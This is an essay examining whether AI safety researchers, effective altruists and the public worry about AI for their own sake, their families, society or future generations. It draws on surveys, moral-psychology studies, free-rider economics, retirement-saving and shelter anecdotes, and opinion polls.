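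AE Studio suggested that effective altruists may be more receptive to work with plainly humanitarian results. Alignment researchers' lower compassion scores don't show that they are more afraid for themselves. A researcher might score lower because she finds the technical problem fascinating, or because she cares more about humanity's long future than about particular people in need.

Both groups were also more neurotic than the general population, meaning more prone to negative emotions. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, suggest that this may be part of what draws people to AI safety. That is possible, but the effective altruists in AE Studio's survey had the same trait and did no technical alignment work. Many of them worked on global health or animal welfare. A trait that both groups share can't explain why one of them chose AI, and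 it doesn't show whom anxious people fear for.

In another set of questions, respondents chose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later. More than 70% of the combined sample were very willing to wait. AE Studio took this as a sign that longtermists are who they say they are. But the questions were about the respondents' own money, so a patient egoist would have answered the same way. A patient egoist would also have more reason than an impatient one to want the extra centuries of life that a superintelligence might provide.

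More than 60% of the alignment researchers supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically. Most respondents were under thirty, and at that age selfish people and longtermists could easily have given the same answer. In Bostrom's models, a healthy twenty-year-old who cares only about her own years of life can have good reason to wait two decades or more for a safer launch. The same answer from an older group might have been a vote for humanity over personal gain.

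AE Studio reported no question about whether respondents feared for their own lives or for their families.

### How many effective altruists are longtermists?

Only about a quarter of the effective altruists in AE Studio's survey agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, and a similar share approved of its shift towards them. On average, they rated AI risk as a somewhat promising cause, behind global health and animal welfare.

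The sample was probably unusual, because the survey was meant for effective altruists who did not do technical alignment work and so left out many of the people most worried about AI. Respondents also seem to have had a strong interest in animals. AE Studio listed the charities that 164 effective altruists picked for their $40, and 81 of them chose an animal charity, while only 17 chose the Long Term Future Fund.

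In the comments, the team that runs the much larger EA Survey objected to AE Studio's conclusion. In the EA Survey's data, people who worked for effective altruist organisations gave the highest priority to AI risk and biosecurity. AE Studio replied that the two surveys had used different questions. Its respondents rated how promising each cause was, and could rate all of them very promising, whereas EA Survey respondents said how many resources each cause should get.

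AE Studio's respondents expected the movement to be more longtermist than they were. They predicted that over 40% would agree with each of the two statements about longtermism. If they misjudged their colleagues, some of them may talk like longtermists in public because they think the view is more common than it is, which would make their public statements weak evidence of their motives. But if the sample was unusual, the respondents may have been right about the movement as a whole.

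In Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, which drew on about 1,850 responses, AI risk tied with global health and poverty as the highest-rated cause. About 70% of respondents rated AI risk a top or near-top priority, including 35% who rated it a top priority. Respondents were neutral on average about whether the effect of our actions on the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good, because one group agreed and another disagreed.

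Survey respondents gave AI higher priority in 2024 than in 2022, while agreement with longtermism fell by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. If people worried about AI only because they were longtermists, agreement with longtermism would probably have risen too. But the fall was tiny, and the survey may not have reached the same people both times.

One commenter asked why anyone would class AI as a longtermist cause when so many effective altruists expect the danger within ten years. The survey team answered that it had not classed AI as anything, but that the two did go together in its data:

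- People who rated AI risk highly wanted to give almost twice as large a share of the movement's resources to longtermist causes.
- People who agreed with the statement about the long-term future tended to give AI a higher priority.

The first result is weaker than it looks because the survey's category was "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", and someone who feared AI only for the sake of people now alive would probably have put the money there too. The second is better evidence that concern for future generations leads some people to AI safety, but it could also arise if people who enter the field for other reasons pick up longtermism from their colleagues.

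Respondents who gave AI a high priority were also more likely to accept a small chance of doing a lot of good, and to think that most of the future's expected value lies in the experiences of digital minds. Some of them may therefore care about a good future whoever lives in it, with no special attachment to human beings. Such people were probably a minority, since respondents on average were mildly sceptical about digital minds.

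An earlier round, *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*, came closer to asking about motive. Respondents tended to say that the movement's abstract principles had mattered more than any specific cause in getting them involved, though 31.5% thought they would probably not have joined if the movement had neglected the causes that interested them most. Many effective altruists seem to have started from a general wish to do good and found their cause afterwards. This is some evidence against the idea that fear of AI brought them in, but people's memories of why they joined a movement are not very reliable, and the question covered all effective altruists, not just people who work on AI risk.

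### Effective altruists and organ donors

Psychologists have also compared effective altruists with people whose unselfishness is hard to doubt. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, *PNAS Nexus*, 2025) used several questionnaires to compare the moral values of 119 effective altruists, 65 people who had given an organ to a stranger, and 176 members of the general public with similar demographics. The table shows how the two altruistic groups differed from the public.

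| Moral value | Effective altruists | Organ donors |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the most good for others, whoever they are | Higher | Higher |
| Overall breadth of moral concern | Higher | Higher |
| Concern for friends and family | Lower | No clear difference |
| Accepting harm to a few for the good of many | Much higher | No higher |
| Loyalty, on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Lower | Lower |
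| Group loyalty, on the Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire | No higher | Higher |
| Respect for authority, returning favours, property rights | Lower | No clear difference |

Effective altruists scored highest of the three groups on impartial beneficence, the principle that people should do the most good they can, no matter who benefits or where. Both altruistic groups also felt more concern than the public for strangers, people on the margins of society and even villains. Neither group scored higher than the public on the general values of care and avoiding harm, probably because nearly everyone endorses those.

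Most surprisingly, effective altruists were more accepting than the public or the organ donors of harming a few people to benefit many, a principle that movement leaders have explicitly rejected. Effective altruists scored 0.96 standard deviations above the public and 1.18 above the organ donors. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average effective altruist was more accepting of such harm than roughly 83% of the public.

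Unselfish motives could also lead someone to gamble with other people's lives over AI. A person who cares impartially about everyone, and accepts harm to some for the good of the rest, could favour a dangerous launch that promised enormous benefits, or a long delay during which many people would die of old age.

The lower concern for friends and family suggests that effective altruists are less likely than other people to put their own families first, at least when they answer a questionnaire about morality. They may love their families as much as anyone and still think it wrong to give them extra moral weight.

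In a companion paper on the same participants, *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues found that the effective altruists reported donating 15.5% of their income, the organ donors 10.5%, and the public significantly less than either. In a task with imaginary money, both altruistic groups were also more willing than the public to give up a small reward so that another person could have a larger one, and the organ donors were the most generous. The organ donors tended to have greater empathy, while the effective altruists tended to reason better.

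Among the effective altruists, however, those who believed most strongly in impartial beneficence did not report giving more money or time than the others. They were also no more likely to choose the more effective charity when a real dollar was at stake. This may be partly because nearly all of them believed in it strongly, which leaves little variation to study. Still, how firmly people state a principle may be a poor guide to how much it moves them.

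These results make it hard to believe that effective altruists in general are secretly selfish, but they are much weaker evidence about why people fear AI. The studies compared moral values, reasoning and generosity, and a woman who gives 15% of her income to prevent malaria might still fear AI mainly because it could kill her.

### Reasons, feelings and fears for a child

In *Feelings about the end of the world* (2026), Hutchinson distinguishes what she thinks is bad about AI risk from what she feels about it. She thinks it is bad because AI might destroy or permanently limit value across the universe for trillions of years, but her feelings are "very often" about her son, who might not reach adulthood.

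She had recently watched a friend cope after his spouse was diagnosed with a condition that had a 1% chance of being fatal. The news hit her hard because her greatest fear for most of her adult life had been her husband's death. Yet she wasn't confident that humanity had even a 99% chance of surviving advanced AI. When she imagines her husband dying, the thought that she would die too eases the sadness slightly, but it doesn't help when she thinks of her son.

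A friend once consoled her by pointing out that AI would raise her son's life expectancy, because he could live so long if it went well. She found this surprisingly reassuring. Her reaction is odd because her stated concern is the next trillion years, and one boy's life expectancy has almost no bearing on that. The chance of a much longer life also leads some people to want AI sooner.

Her account suggests that the trillions of years are a real motive, not a cover for her fear for her son. She tries not to dwell on her feelings because she fears that doing so could make it harder to enjoy life and get things done. She also thinks that people have a duty to improve the world but not to feel its sadness. Her strongest fear may therefore hinder her work, while the more abstract reason keeps her doing it.

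Hutchinson describes other people who react in very different ways. One friend compares his life to walking over a very high glass bridge, where everything is normal until he looks down. Another, who thinks doom is likely and close, stays calm by telling herself "we will win". Someone else was depressed for a couple of months after AI progressed faster than they had expected. She also mentions people who may be terrified of death, people who are angry that humanity might destroy itself for profit, and people who feel little and just think about the risk. She suspects that some really do feel the loss of the whole future.

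All such reports need careful reading because, as she points out, people worry about sounding crazy if they express strong feelings and callous if they don't. She adds that effective altruists are especially likely to worry about having the "wrong" reaction. Aaronson met a similar expectation in 2023 while working on safety at OpenAI. His Bay Area friends approved of his work but wondered why he didn't seem "more sad and defeated" while doing it.

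### One's own death as a reason and as a message

*My most likely reason to die young is AI x-risk*, by a pseudonymous safety worker, seems at first to be the clearest case of fear for oneself. The writer based his calculation on other people's published estimates. His own rough guess was much gloomier, a 25% chance of existential catastrophe if AI matched human abilities and an even chance that AI would match them by 2040.

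But his aim was to show that AI is a danger to people alive today, which he thought talk of longtermism obscured. He had seen newcomers get stuck on whether future people matter, or whether to act on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, before they had heard any argument about AI. He told a critic that the point was fairly obvious to anyone who accepted the published estimates, and that he used his own early death as an "emotionally visceral" way to make it. So he chose the title partly for its effect on readers. He says that even the motivation he draws from the danger to himself comes from his sense of duty and virtue, because he is working on a real danger to most people alive.

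He also noted that anyone who lived a few years past the arrival of such an AI could probably live as long as they liked. On that view, a young person who dies because of AI loses far more than one who dies in a car crash in a world without AI.

Some readers disliked the post. One worried about the mental health of young effective altruists and thought that, for some he had met, suicide or risky behaviour was a greater danger over the next decade than any existential risk. Another suspected that thinking about one's own death makes people less playful and imaginative, and compared them to a general who makes more mistakes because he obsesses over his own survival. If that is right, fear for oneself might bring people into the field and then make them worse at the job. Neither reader had data. The post's writer thought a vivid sense of danger could also correct the habit of treating AI risk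 as abstract and far away.

### Curiosity and self-importance

Some motives concern neither survival nor anybody's welfare. Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, wrote that he might accept up to a 2% chance of existential catastrophe in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He called this his "Faust parameter", after the scholar who sold his soul for knowledge. (Some readers took it for his estimate of the danger. He then gave that separately, and it also came to about 2% for the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction.)

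If the catastrophe were extinction, a 2% chance of it would amount to 164 million deaths on average. A person who put humanity's long future first would refuse the bargain. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* implies that it would be better to wait twenty million years for the answers than to take the risk. Someone who feared mainly for his own life might refuse too. Aaronson may want to know the answers himself, which could be selfish, or he may want humanity to know them. The young Yudkowsky, who hoped that a superintelligence would discover the meaning of life, is hard to classify for the same reason.

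Aaronson traced his lack of terror to his childhood, when bullies tormented him for being clever and school administrators held him back. When people urged him to fear a being only because it was alien and far more intelligent than he was, he felt they were asking him to act like the bullies. He called this an "emotional answer" to an emotional question, and gave separate arguments for thinking that great intelligence and terrible goals don't combine easily. He also wrote that if it ever came to a war with a superintelligence, he didn't yet know whose side he would be on. His position doesn't fit a choice between fear for oneself and fear for humanity.

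Beth, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, had planned to work on AI safety but gave up the idea after deciding that biased thinking had caused most of her belief in the risk. One of the biases she named was "self-aggrandizing motivated reasoning". It is flattering to believe that the world needs one's own skills to survive. This motive is selfish but doesn't involve fear of death, and people are unlikely to admit to it while it still influences them. Beth also had objections to the arguments themselves, which she offered to set out separately.

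### What a training programme counts as the right reasons

Organisations that train AI safety researchers have a practical interest in applicants' motives. MATS, a research fellowship that takes about 120 people at a time, wants applicants who work on AI safety "for the right reasons". Its paper *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* examines how well MATS could measure this among the roughly 2,200 applicants to its summer 2026 programme.

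Applicants ranked the risks from AI, and the main measure was how closely each ranking matched a reference ranking. Mentors later listed the applicants they wanted. They listed 3.8% of the applicants with scores in the lowest fifth, compared with 15.1% of those in the highest fifth. How many kinds of AI safety activity applicants had taken part in predicted almost nothing.

The ranking question seems useful for choosing fellows, but it measures agreement about the dangers, not why applicants care about them. An applicant who thinks AI takeover is the greatest danger because it would kill him could get full marks, and so could one who worked out the expected answer to advance his career. Applicants also submitted material about their motivation, which would be more relevant here, though people competing for a place have strong reasons to sound unselfish.

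Programmes like this also affect what later surveys find. If they favour people who rank the risks in a certain way, alignment researchers may agree with each other more than everyone who wanted to join the field would.

Most other studies of the field were not designed to find out whom people in AI safety fear for. *Big Picture AI Safety*, for example, drew on 17 interviews with AI safety experts about what the field is trying to achieve and which views are contested. MATS surveyed 123 of its former fellows in 2025 about their jobs, funding and publications, and about how the programme had helped them.

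### The question to ask

Effective altruists report that concern for other people is a large part of what moves them, and their donations support this. Concern for future generations moves some of those who put AI first, but the movement is divided about longtermism, and many of its members rate AI highly anyway. The evidence on alignment researchers is thinner and includes nothing comparable to the donations. Some people who worry about AI clearly fear for themselves and their families. How common this fear is, and how much of their work depends on it, is unknown because the published survey results include no question about it.

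A better question would be whether people would keep working on AI risk if one of their reasons disappeared. Just adding "Are you afraid that AI will kill you?" would not help much. Hutchinson could truthfully name her son if asked what frightens her, and the distant future if asked why extinction would be bad, but neither answer would show why she does this work.

An anonymous survey could ask AI safety researchers whether they would quit in each of two cases. In the first, they learn that they and everyone they love are certain to survive an AI catastrophe in comfort, while most other people will die. In the second, they learn that the catastrophe can't happen for 150 years, by which time everyone now alive will be dead. A researcher who would quit in both cases is probably working for herself and her family. One who would quit only in the second cares about people now alive, including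 strangers. One who would stay in both cares about people who don't exist yet, or about humanity itself.

The question should say that the work in the second case would be just as useful and could only be done now. Otherwise, a longtermist might quit because 150 years leaves others plenty of time to solve the problem. It should also say that people who quit would keep the same salary and colleagues, since some would otherwise stay for those.

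## What would a purely self-interested person do about AI risk?

No one has surveyed AI safety researchers about whose lives they are trying to save, but their behaviour offers another kind of evidence. A purely selfish person who feared an AI catastrophe would probably not try to prevent it.

### Why fear for oneself is a weak reason to help

Suppose a woman's gift to an AI safety group lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion. If she values her own life at $10 million, the figure US government agencies use, the reduction in her own risk is worth one cent to her. Across 8.2 billion people, the gift saves 8.2 lives on average.

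When Eli Lifland compared causes, he used an estimate that $3 billion would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. At that rate, a gift that lowers the risk by one chance in a billion might cost about $3,000. That is a bargain for a donor who cares equally about everyone, but the benefit to a selfish donor is worth only about a penny.

Economists call this a free-rider problem. If humanity avoids extinction, everyone benefits, including those who did nothing to help. Suppose every American paid $1,000 towards a programme that lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Each would get $10,000 worth of safety. But someone who kept their $1,000 while the other 330 million paid would lose only about three thousandths of a cent's worth of safety. A selfish person should therefore support a law that makes everyone pay, but try to avoid paying themselves.

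Jones can therefore justify large safety budgets from what he calls "a selfish perspective" without giving any selfish individual a reason to donate, because the single decision-maker in his model represents everybody. *The Economics of p(doom)* also models a planner acting for society, who would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the danger, even if the risk were as low as sceptics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimate.

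Even under more generous assumptions, the gift is worth little to the selfish donor. If she expects superintelligence to give her 1,400 years of life instead of 40, her life might be worth 35 times as much to her, and the gift would be worth 35 cents. If she also loves five relatives as much as herself, it would be worth about two dollars, so fear for her family doesn't justify the gift either.

Even a very slight concern for strangers makes far more difference. At Lifland's price, the $3,000 gift is worthwhile for anyone who values a stranger's life at least 1/27,000 as much as their own. Few donors make this calculation, but weak altruism explains donations to AI safety much better than a wish to stay alive does.

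### Selfish reasons to join in anyway

The economist Mancur Olson made the free-rider problem famous in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that selfish people may still contribute if there are "selective incentives", meaning rewards only for contributors or penalties only for non-contributors.

A purely self-interested person could have several reasons to work on AI safety. It pays a salary, which may be reason enough for someone who couldn't earn more elsewhere. It can also bring admiration and friends who share one's worries. Someone who ultimately wants these rewards is acting from self-interest, but not from fear. A person who joined for the friends could be just as happy in a movement against some other danger.

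Fear for oneself can still motivate people with unusual influence. If a president or the head of a leading AI company could lower the risk by one percentage point, that would be worth $100,000 to them for their own safety alone. Wealth is less useful, because at Lifland's price a billionaire would have to value his own life at $3 trillion for a donation to make selfish sense.

Other people overestimate their influence. A researcher who turns down an extra $100,000 a year for purely selfish reasons would have to believe that each year of her work lowers the risk by one percentage point. If a thousand researchers each believed this, their expected reductions would add up to 1,000 percentage points a year, ten times the maximum possible risk.

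Social scientists met the same puzzle when they studied protest against nuclear power. In *Soft Incentives and Collective Action*, Opp (1986) summarised the standard explanation that people work for a shared benefit only if they think their own contribution has some influence, and otherwise need selective incentives. Opp complained that economists tended to consider only material incentives, not "soft" ones such as the approval of friends.

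Researchers who tested Olson's theory on protesters usually asked them about their beliefs and rewards, and reached different conclusions. Some found that people took part for private rewards, mostly social or psychological. Others found that people took part when they wanted the shared benefit, thought the group could succeed and considered their own participation important. These people may have been selfish and overestimated their influence, or they may have been unselfish, in which case even a tiny chance of success would be enough to justify the effort.

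The same questions would work for AI campaigners. If a campaigner thinks she changes the risk by one in a billion and gives up her weekends anyway, she can't be doing it to save her own life, unless she has never weighed that change in risk against her lost weekends.

### Spending sooner

A selfish person may do little to prevent extinction, but she can still adapt to the risk, most obviously by spending her money sooner.

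Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, work out how a person's response to AI risk depends on whom she cares about. Let *m* be her yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes and *M* the yearly chance of human extinction. If she is selfish, she multiplies the value of anything a year away by (1 − *m*)(1 − *M*), the chance that she will be alive to enjoy it. The two risks matter to her in the same way, because either would kill her.

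Someone who cares as much about her descendants as about herself multiplies by (1 − *M*) alone, as long as births keep pace with deaths. Her children can enjoy the savings if she dies, but nobody can if humanity goes extinct. The table applies these formulas to a benefit thirty years away, assuming *m* is 1%.

| Concern for | Weight with no extinction risk | Weight with a 5% extinction risk each year |
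|---|---|---|
| Oneself | 74% | 16% |
| Oneself and one's descendants equally | 100% | 21% |

Both weights fall by nearly four-fifths. A grandmother saving for her grandchildren has as much reason to stop saving as a man saving for his own cruise. So if people who fear AI spend sooner, that suggests they believe what they say about the danger, but it doesn't show that they are selfish.

Growiec and Prettner are gloomier. They conclude that people who accept the risk of extinction become more impatient and so have less incentive to invest in preventing it, except when they believe that a particular measure will lower the risk. That exception may cover most of the cases that matter, because Growiec and Prettner infer the weaker incentive from impatience and don't model prevention.

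Suppose a woman has a 2% yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes. If the risk of extinction adds 1 percentage point a year, cutting that risk by a tenth of a point gives her about fourteen more months of life on average. If it adds 10 points a year, the same cut gives her less than one month, as the paradox predicts. But halving the extinction risk gives her about seven more years in the first case and six in the second. So if safety work removes a fixed share of the risk, her incentive is nearly the same in both cases.

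Their paper is theoretical and contains no data on how people who fear extinction behave, but it cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average. People that impatient already give very little weight to their retirement, so a few extra percentage points of extinction risk might not visibly change what they do.

### Retirement savings

In November 2026 Business Insider asked six people who work on AI safety whether their fears had changed how they handled money. The table draws on two summaries of the interviews, Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* and Ημέρα's *Σύνταξη ή Αποκάλυψη;* (2026).

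| Person | Estimated danger from AI | Retirement saving |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99.9% chance of extinction within a century, unless humanity changes course | Pays in the maximum |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, policy analyst | About 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime | Continues |
| Nate Soares, research institute president | Over 50% chance of extinction within ten years | Stopped about ten years ago |
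| David Krueger, campaigner | Over 50% chance of extinction, possibly within five years | Spends no time planning it |
| Adam Gleave, research nonprofit head | 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction within decades | Saves more |
| Andreas Kirsch, former Google DeepMind scientist | A disaster on the scale of Covid-19 quite likely within five years without precautions; extinction possible | Unchanged |

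Yampolskiy, who gives the highest estimate, saves as much as he can because he would rather not be poor if he survives. Saving can make sense even at his estimate of 99.9%. If the risk were the same every year for a century, he would still have a 25% chance of being alive in twenty years to spend the money.

Gleave saves more because he fears superintelligence will take his job. He has invested part of his money in companies that could profit from AI, such as chipmakers, and keeps about half his investments in broad global stock indices. A prudent selfish person might do the same. Yampolskiy refuses to invest directly in the laboratories building advanced AI. His shares would have almost no effect on the danger, so a purely selfish investor would have no such objection.

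*How much money should we be saving for retirement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that people estimate the chance that transformative AI will not arrive before they retire, and save that percentage of what they would otherwise save. In ordinary economic models, this is roughly right for someone who values each doubling of spending equally (Jones's γ of 1). If γ is 2, a person with a 50% chance of needing the money should still plan for a ratio of retirement spending to current spending that is about 71% of the usual ratio, because being poor would hurt so much.

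People also stop saving for reasons unrelated to extinction. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* contrasts Soares with Elon Musk, who said in January 2026 that AI would create so much wealth that retirement savings would be "irrelevant". Pessimists and optimists about AI can therefore both choose not to save. *You can't really bet on doom* also points out that many people are bad at saving.

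Few respondents to a poll of Business Insider's newsletter readers accepted the hopeful version. Briefly's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?* reports that, of about 200 respondents, 6% would leave their retirement to AI and roughly 94% would keep saving. Respondents chose whether to take part, and the question was about abundance, so the poll doesn't measure how many people have stopped saving out of fear. The other evidence on savings is anecdotal, often about people whom journalists probably chose for their striking decisions.

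Some of these anecdotes are also less clear than they seem. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) reports that Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, was not paying into his retirement account because he wanted money he could reach quickly in a disaster. That is a reason to save differently, but not necessarily to save less. Anton Korinek, an economist who studies AI, and his wife Sharon took a very expensive holiday and had stopped planning for their children's college fees. They expected AI to become smarter than most humans, so they doubted their children would go to college at all.

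### Degrees and children

A degree is also an investment, since students give up several years for benefits that last decades. Anyone who expects to die soon has less reason to finish one. Futurism's *AGI In the Sky* reports that Alice Blair, who entered MIT in 2023, left because she feared she "might not be alive to graduate".

Joshua Clymer's reasons were more mixed. He took a gap year from Columbia University, spent part of it at the Center for AI Safety, and told Marketplace he didn't expect to return to Columbia. He wanted to help prevent a catastrophe, but he also expected AI to take most jobs within two decades and wanted to work in AI safety while those jobs still existed. He compared his situation to getting a diagnosis from a doctor, and said it made him want to go home and hug his parents.

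Krueger has chosen not to have children, according to Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*. If AI influenced the decision, he might want to spare a child an early death or keep his time for his work. Growiec and Prettner's model suggests another possible reason. Children normally let something of a person live on after death, but they can't if everyone dies at once. His choice could come from concern for a child, for humanity or for his own legacy.

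### Shelters and cryonics

Shelters are better evidence of self-interest because they mainly protect the people inside. A $10,000 shelter is worth building for selfish reasons if it raises the builder's chance of survival by one in a thousand. At Lifland's price, giving the same $10,000 to AI safety would raise that chance by about three in a billion. So a selfish person should prefer a shelter to a donation unless the shelter is almost certain to be useless.

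A shelter might well be useless against a superintelligence that set out to use the whole planet for its own purposes. Shelters make more sense against other disasters AI could cause, such as an engineered disease or a collapse of public order. A person who buys one may therefore fear a catastrophe they could survive rather than extinction.

The best-known stories are about technology executives, and many rely on rumour. Fortune (2025) reported a book's account that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had planned to build a bunker before AGI was released. Neither he nor OpenAI responded to Fortune's questions. The BBC reported in October 2025 that Mark Zuckerberg had bought eleven properties in Palo Alto, for a reported $110 million, and had apparently added 7,000 square feet of underground space, which some neighbours call a bunker although his building permits list it as basements.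 Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, has spoken of "apocalypse insurance", but that could cover many dangers besides AI.

Even if all of these were real shelters, they would be weak evidence that their owners cared only about themselves. Zuckerberg is rich enough that $110 million is a small expense, and he could easily pay for both a bunker and safety research.

Cryonics protects against dying too early to benefit from superintelligence. It doesn't protect against an AI that destroys the freezers, so a selfish person who signs up still needs the future to go well for somebody. Signing up also lets her be more patient about when superintelligence is launched. Under Bostrom's formula, a typical 80-year-old should want an immediate launch if the risk is below 32%, but if cryonics had an even chance of working, that limit would fall to about 19%. Kurzweil's plan to have his body frozen and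 Yudkowsky's early support for cryonics can't show that fear of AI leads people to sign up, because they are individual cases and both men hoped for very long lives before AI seemed close.

### Building AI first

A selfish person with the means might try to build superintelligence before anyone else. In Gilson's interview, Jones describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does what seems best for itself and all end up worse off. Each reasons that the others will continue anyway and that "maybe I'm safer than the other people".

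This reasoning can appeal to both selfish and unselfish developers. Suppose a founder believes that a rival's system has a 20% chance of killing everyone and that hers has a 19% chance. Winning the race would lower her own risk of death by one percentage point, which is worth $100,000 at the usual value of a life, and would save 82 million lives on average. Both are reasons to race, provided that racing doesn't make either system more dangerous.

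The two motives would lead to different choices if a founder's own system were riskier than her rival's. Suppose hers had a 21% chance of killing everyone and her rival's had a 20% chance. A founder who cared about humanity would let her rival win. A selfish founder might go ahead, because even if she valued her life at $1 billion, the extra risk would cost her only $10 million, and her share of the company could be worth far more. It is hard to identify anyone in this position, since a founder can nearly always persuade herself that she is the careful one. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all said that AI could cause human extinction, yet they continue to build it, which fits either motive.

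### When one person does both

Soares no longer pays into his retirement account, but he also told an interviewer, "I do everything I can to stop this eventuality." He can think extinction is likely enough to make saving pointless and still try to prevent it, for his own sake or for everyone's. An anonymous commenter on *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* also had a mixed response. After concluding that powerful AI would come about twenty years sooner than expected, the commenter sought counselling, spent more freely and threw more parties, but also kept saving for retirement, moved into AI work and began giving only to groups that reduce existential risk.

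What people give up is better evidence of their motives than how they save. Ημέρα reports that Krueger says he gave up enormous financial incentives to work on AI risk. A purely selfish person would have taken the money unless he thought his own work could noticeably change the risk, or valued the standing it brought him more than the pay. Krueger's choice is evidence against simple self-preservation as his motive, but it doesn't show whether he is working for people now alive or for later generations.

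Rambler's *Нейросети сотрут нас всех* describes a young safety researcher in the San Francisco area, whom it calls Henry, who thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will soon threaten all of humanity. He is planning a home-made shelter that he says would cost $10,000, including three years of food. He has also given up dating to concentrate on his work, and he donates a third of his income to AI safety groups. If he donates $50,000 a year, that would buy him about 17 cents' worth of safety at Lifland's price. Fear for himself could explain the shelter, but it doesn't explain the donations well.

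## Is the public afraid for itself or for society?

Most people who worry about AI have never worked on it, donated to prevent a catastrophe or looked up the price of a shelter, so most of the evidence about whom they fear for comes from polls.

In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, a group that runs psychological studies, asked 403 people in the United States how concerned they were about AI's effects on their own lives and on society. According to Travis M.'s *Study Report*, 43% were more concerned about society, 2.4% about their own lives, and 54% were equally concerned about both.

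On the five-point scale, 55% of respondents chose one of the two highest levels of concern for society, and 35% did so for their own lives. The average gap between the two ratings was about half a point, so people who were more concerned for society must have rated that concern only a little more than one point higher on average.

This looks like public spirit, but it could also come from people who simply expect society to come off worse than they will.

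### Expecting other people to come off worse

Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans what they expected from AI rather than how they felt about it. In February, 40% expected AI's impact on society over the next 20 years to be negative, and 31% expected a negative impact on themselves. These expectations don't measure how much people care, but they lean the same way as the answers to Clearer Thinking's survey. At least part of the gap in that survey probably comes from what people think will happen to themselves and to society.

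Two other polls show a similar pattern. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in March 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, while 30% of workers were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. YouGov (2026) found around the start of June that 41% expected AI to have mainly negative effects on the economy and only 17% mainly positive ones. People were almost evenly divided about its effects on their own lives, with 37% positive and 35% negative.

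| Survey | Worried or negative about oneself | Worried or negative about others |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer Thinking (Travis M.), October 2025 | 35% highly concerned about their own lives | 55% highly concerned about society |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 31% | 40%, for society |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | 30% of workers, about their own jobs | 70%, about jobs in general |
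| YouGov, May–June 2026 | 35% | 41%, for the economy |

Such answers can be accurate. If AI eliminated one job in five, everyone who expected fewer jobs would be right, and so would the four workers in five who expected to keep theirs. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, suspects instead that people find it hard to "picture themselves on the losing end". YouGov also notes that in its past polling on many topics, Americans have been more positive about their own lives than about other Americans' lives.

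Some evidence supports Triantoro. In focus groups run by the research firm Engagious, the claim that AI is making people dumber was unpersuasive because participants who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber, though they did worry about children. Misinformation was the top worry in Clearer Thinking's survey, but in Quinnipiac's March poll 56% of Americans were confident that they could tell a real video from an AI fake. 28% had shared a video that they later found out was fake. People who think they can spot fakes have more reason to fear that others will be fooled than that they will be fooled themselves.

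The news may also widen the gap. People know their own jobs and families firsthand but learn about everyone else's mostly from news reports, which cover layoffs more often than ordinary workdays. A woman whose own work has hardly changed could read about AI every morning and conclude that the country is in trouble. Her concern for society might be partly selfish, because mass unemployment or a collapse of public trust would eventually affect her too.

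Many people are also pessimistic about what AI will do to their own lives. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while only 31% in Pew's survey expected it to affect them negatively. Most of the difference may come from the answer options. Pew let people answer "equally positive and negative" or "not sure", and almost half did. Among those who took a side, 57% were negative in Pew's survey and 62% in Quinnipiac's.

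### Why the gap is probably not about extinction

People can expect AI to take other people's jobs but not their own. But anyone who thinks AI is likely to cause human extinction in their lifetime has as much reason to worry about their own life as about society. So the 43% who worried more about society were probably thinking of other dangers.

Their more specific answers fit this. Clearer Thinking also asked about 16 possible problems, and the three that worried people most were misinformation, scams and the use of AI by authoritarian governments. Superintelligence came thirteenth, although its definition mentioned possible harm to humanity. The average respondent was still more than "somewhat concerned" about it.

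Someone might also worry about society alone if they expected extinction to come after their own death. That would be evidence of concern for others, and it should be most common among older people, who have fewer years left to live. Pew Research Center's results by age suggest otherwise. Among adults under 30, 48% expected a negative impact on society and 37% on themselves, a gap of 11 points. Among those aged 65 or over, the figures were 35% and 28%, a gap of seven points. This is a weak test because many in the oldest group weren't sure how AI would affect them, but it gives no sign that the gap comes from people who expect to die before any harm occurs.

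### Do policy views follow self-interest?

Fear of losing one's own job can't explain most of the support for AI policies that protect workers. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports an Associated Press-NORC Center poll in which about eight in ten adults wanted the government to make protecting the workforce a priority. In Quinnipiac's March poll, only three in ten workers were concerned about their own jobs. Some supporters who aren't worried about their own jobs may still fear for their children's jobs or for the economy they depend on.

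Data centres come closer to a test of self-interest, because they affect people who live nearby in ways they don't affect the rest of the country. In YouGov's poll, 60% of Americans would oppose one in their own community, while 48% thought new data centres were bad for the country. So at least 12% objected to having one nearby without thinking they were bad for the country. When Quinnipiac offered opponents three possible reasons for their view, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. These problems mostly affect opponents themselves and their neighbours. But most opponents could also have thought data centres were bad for the country.

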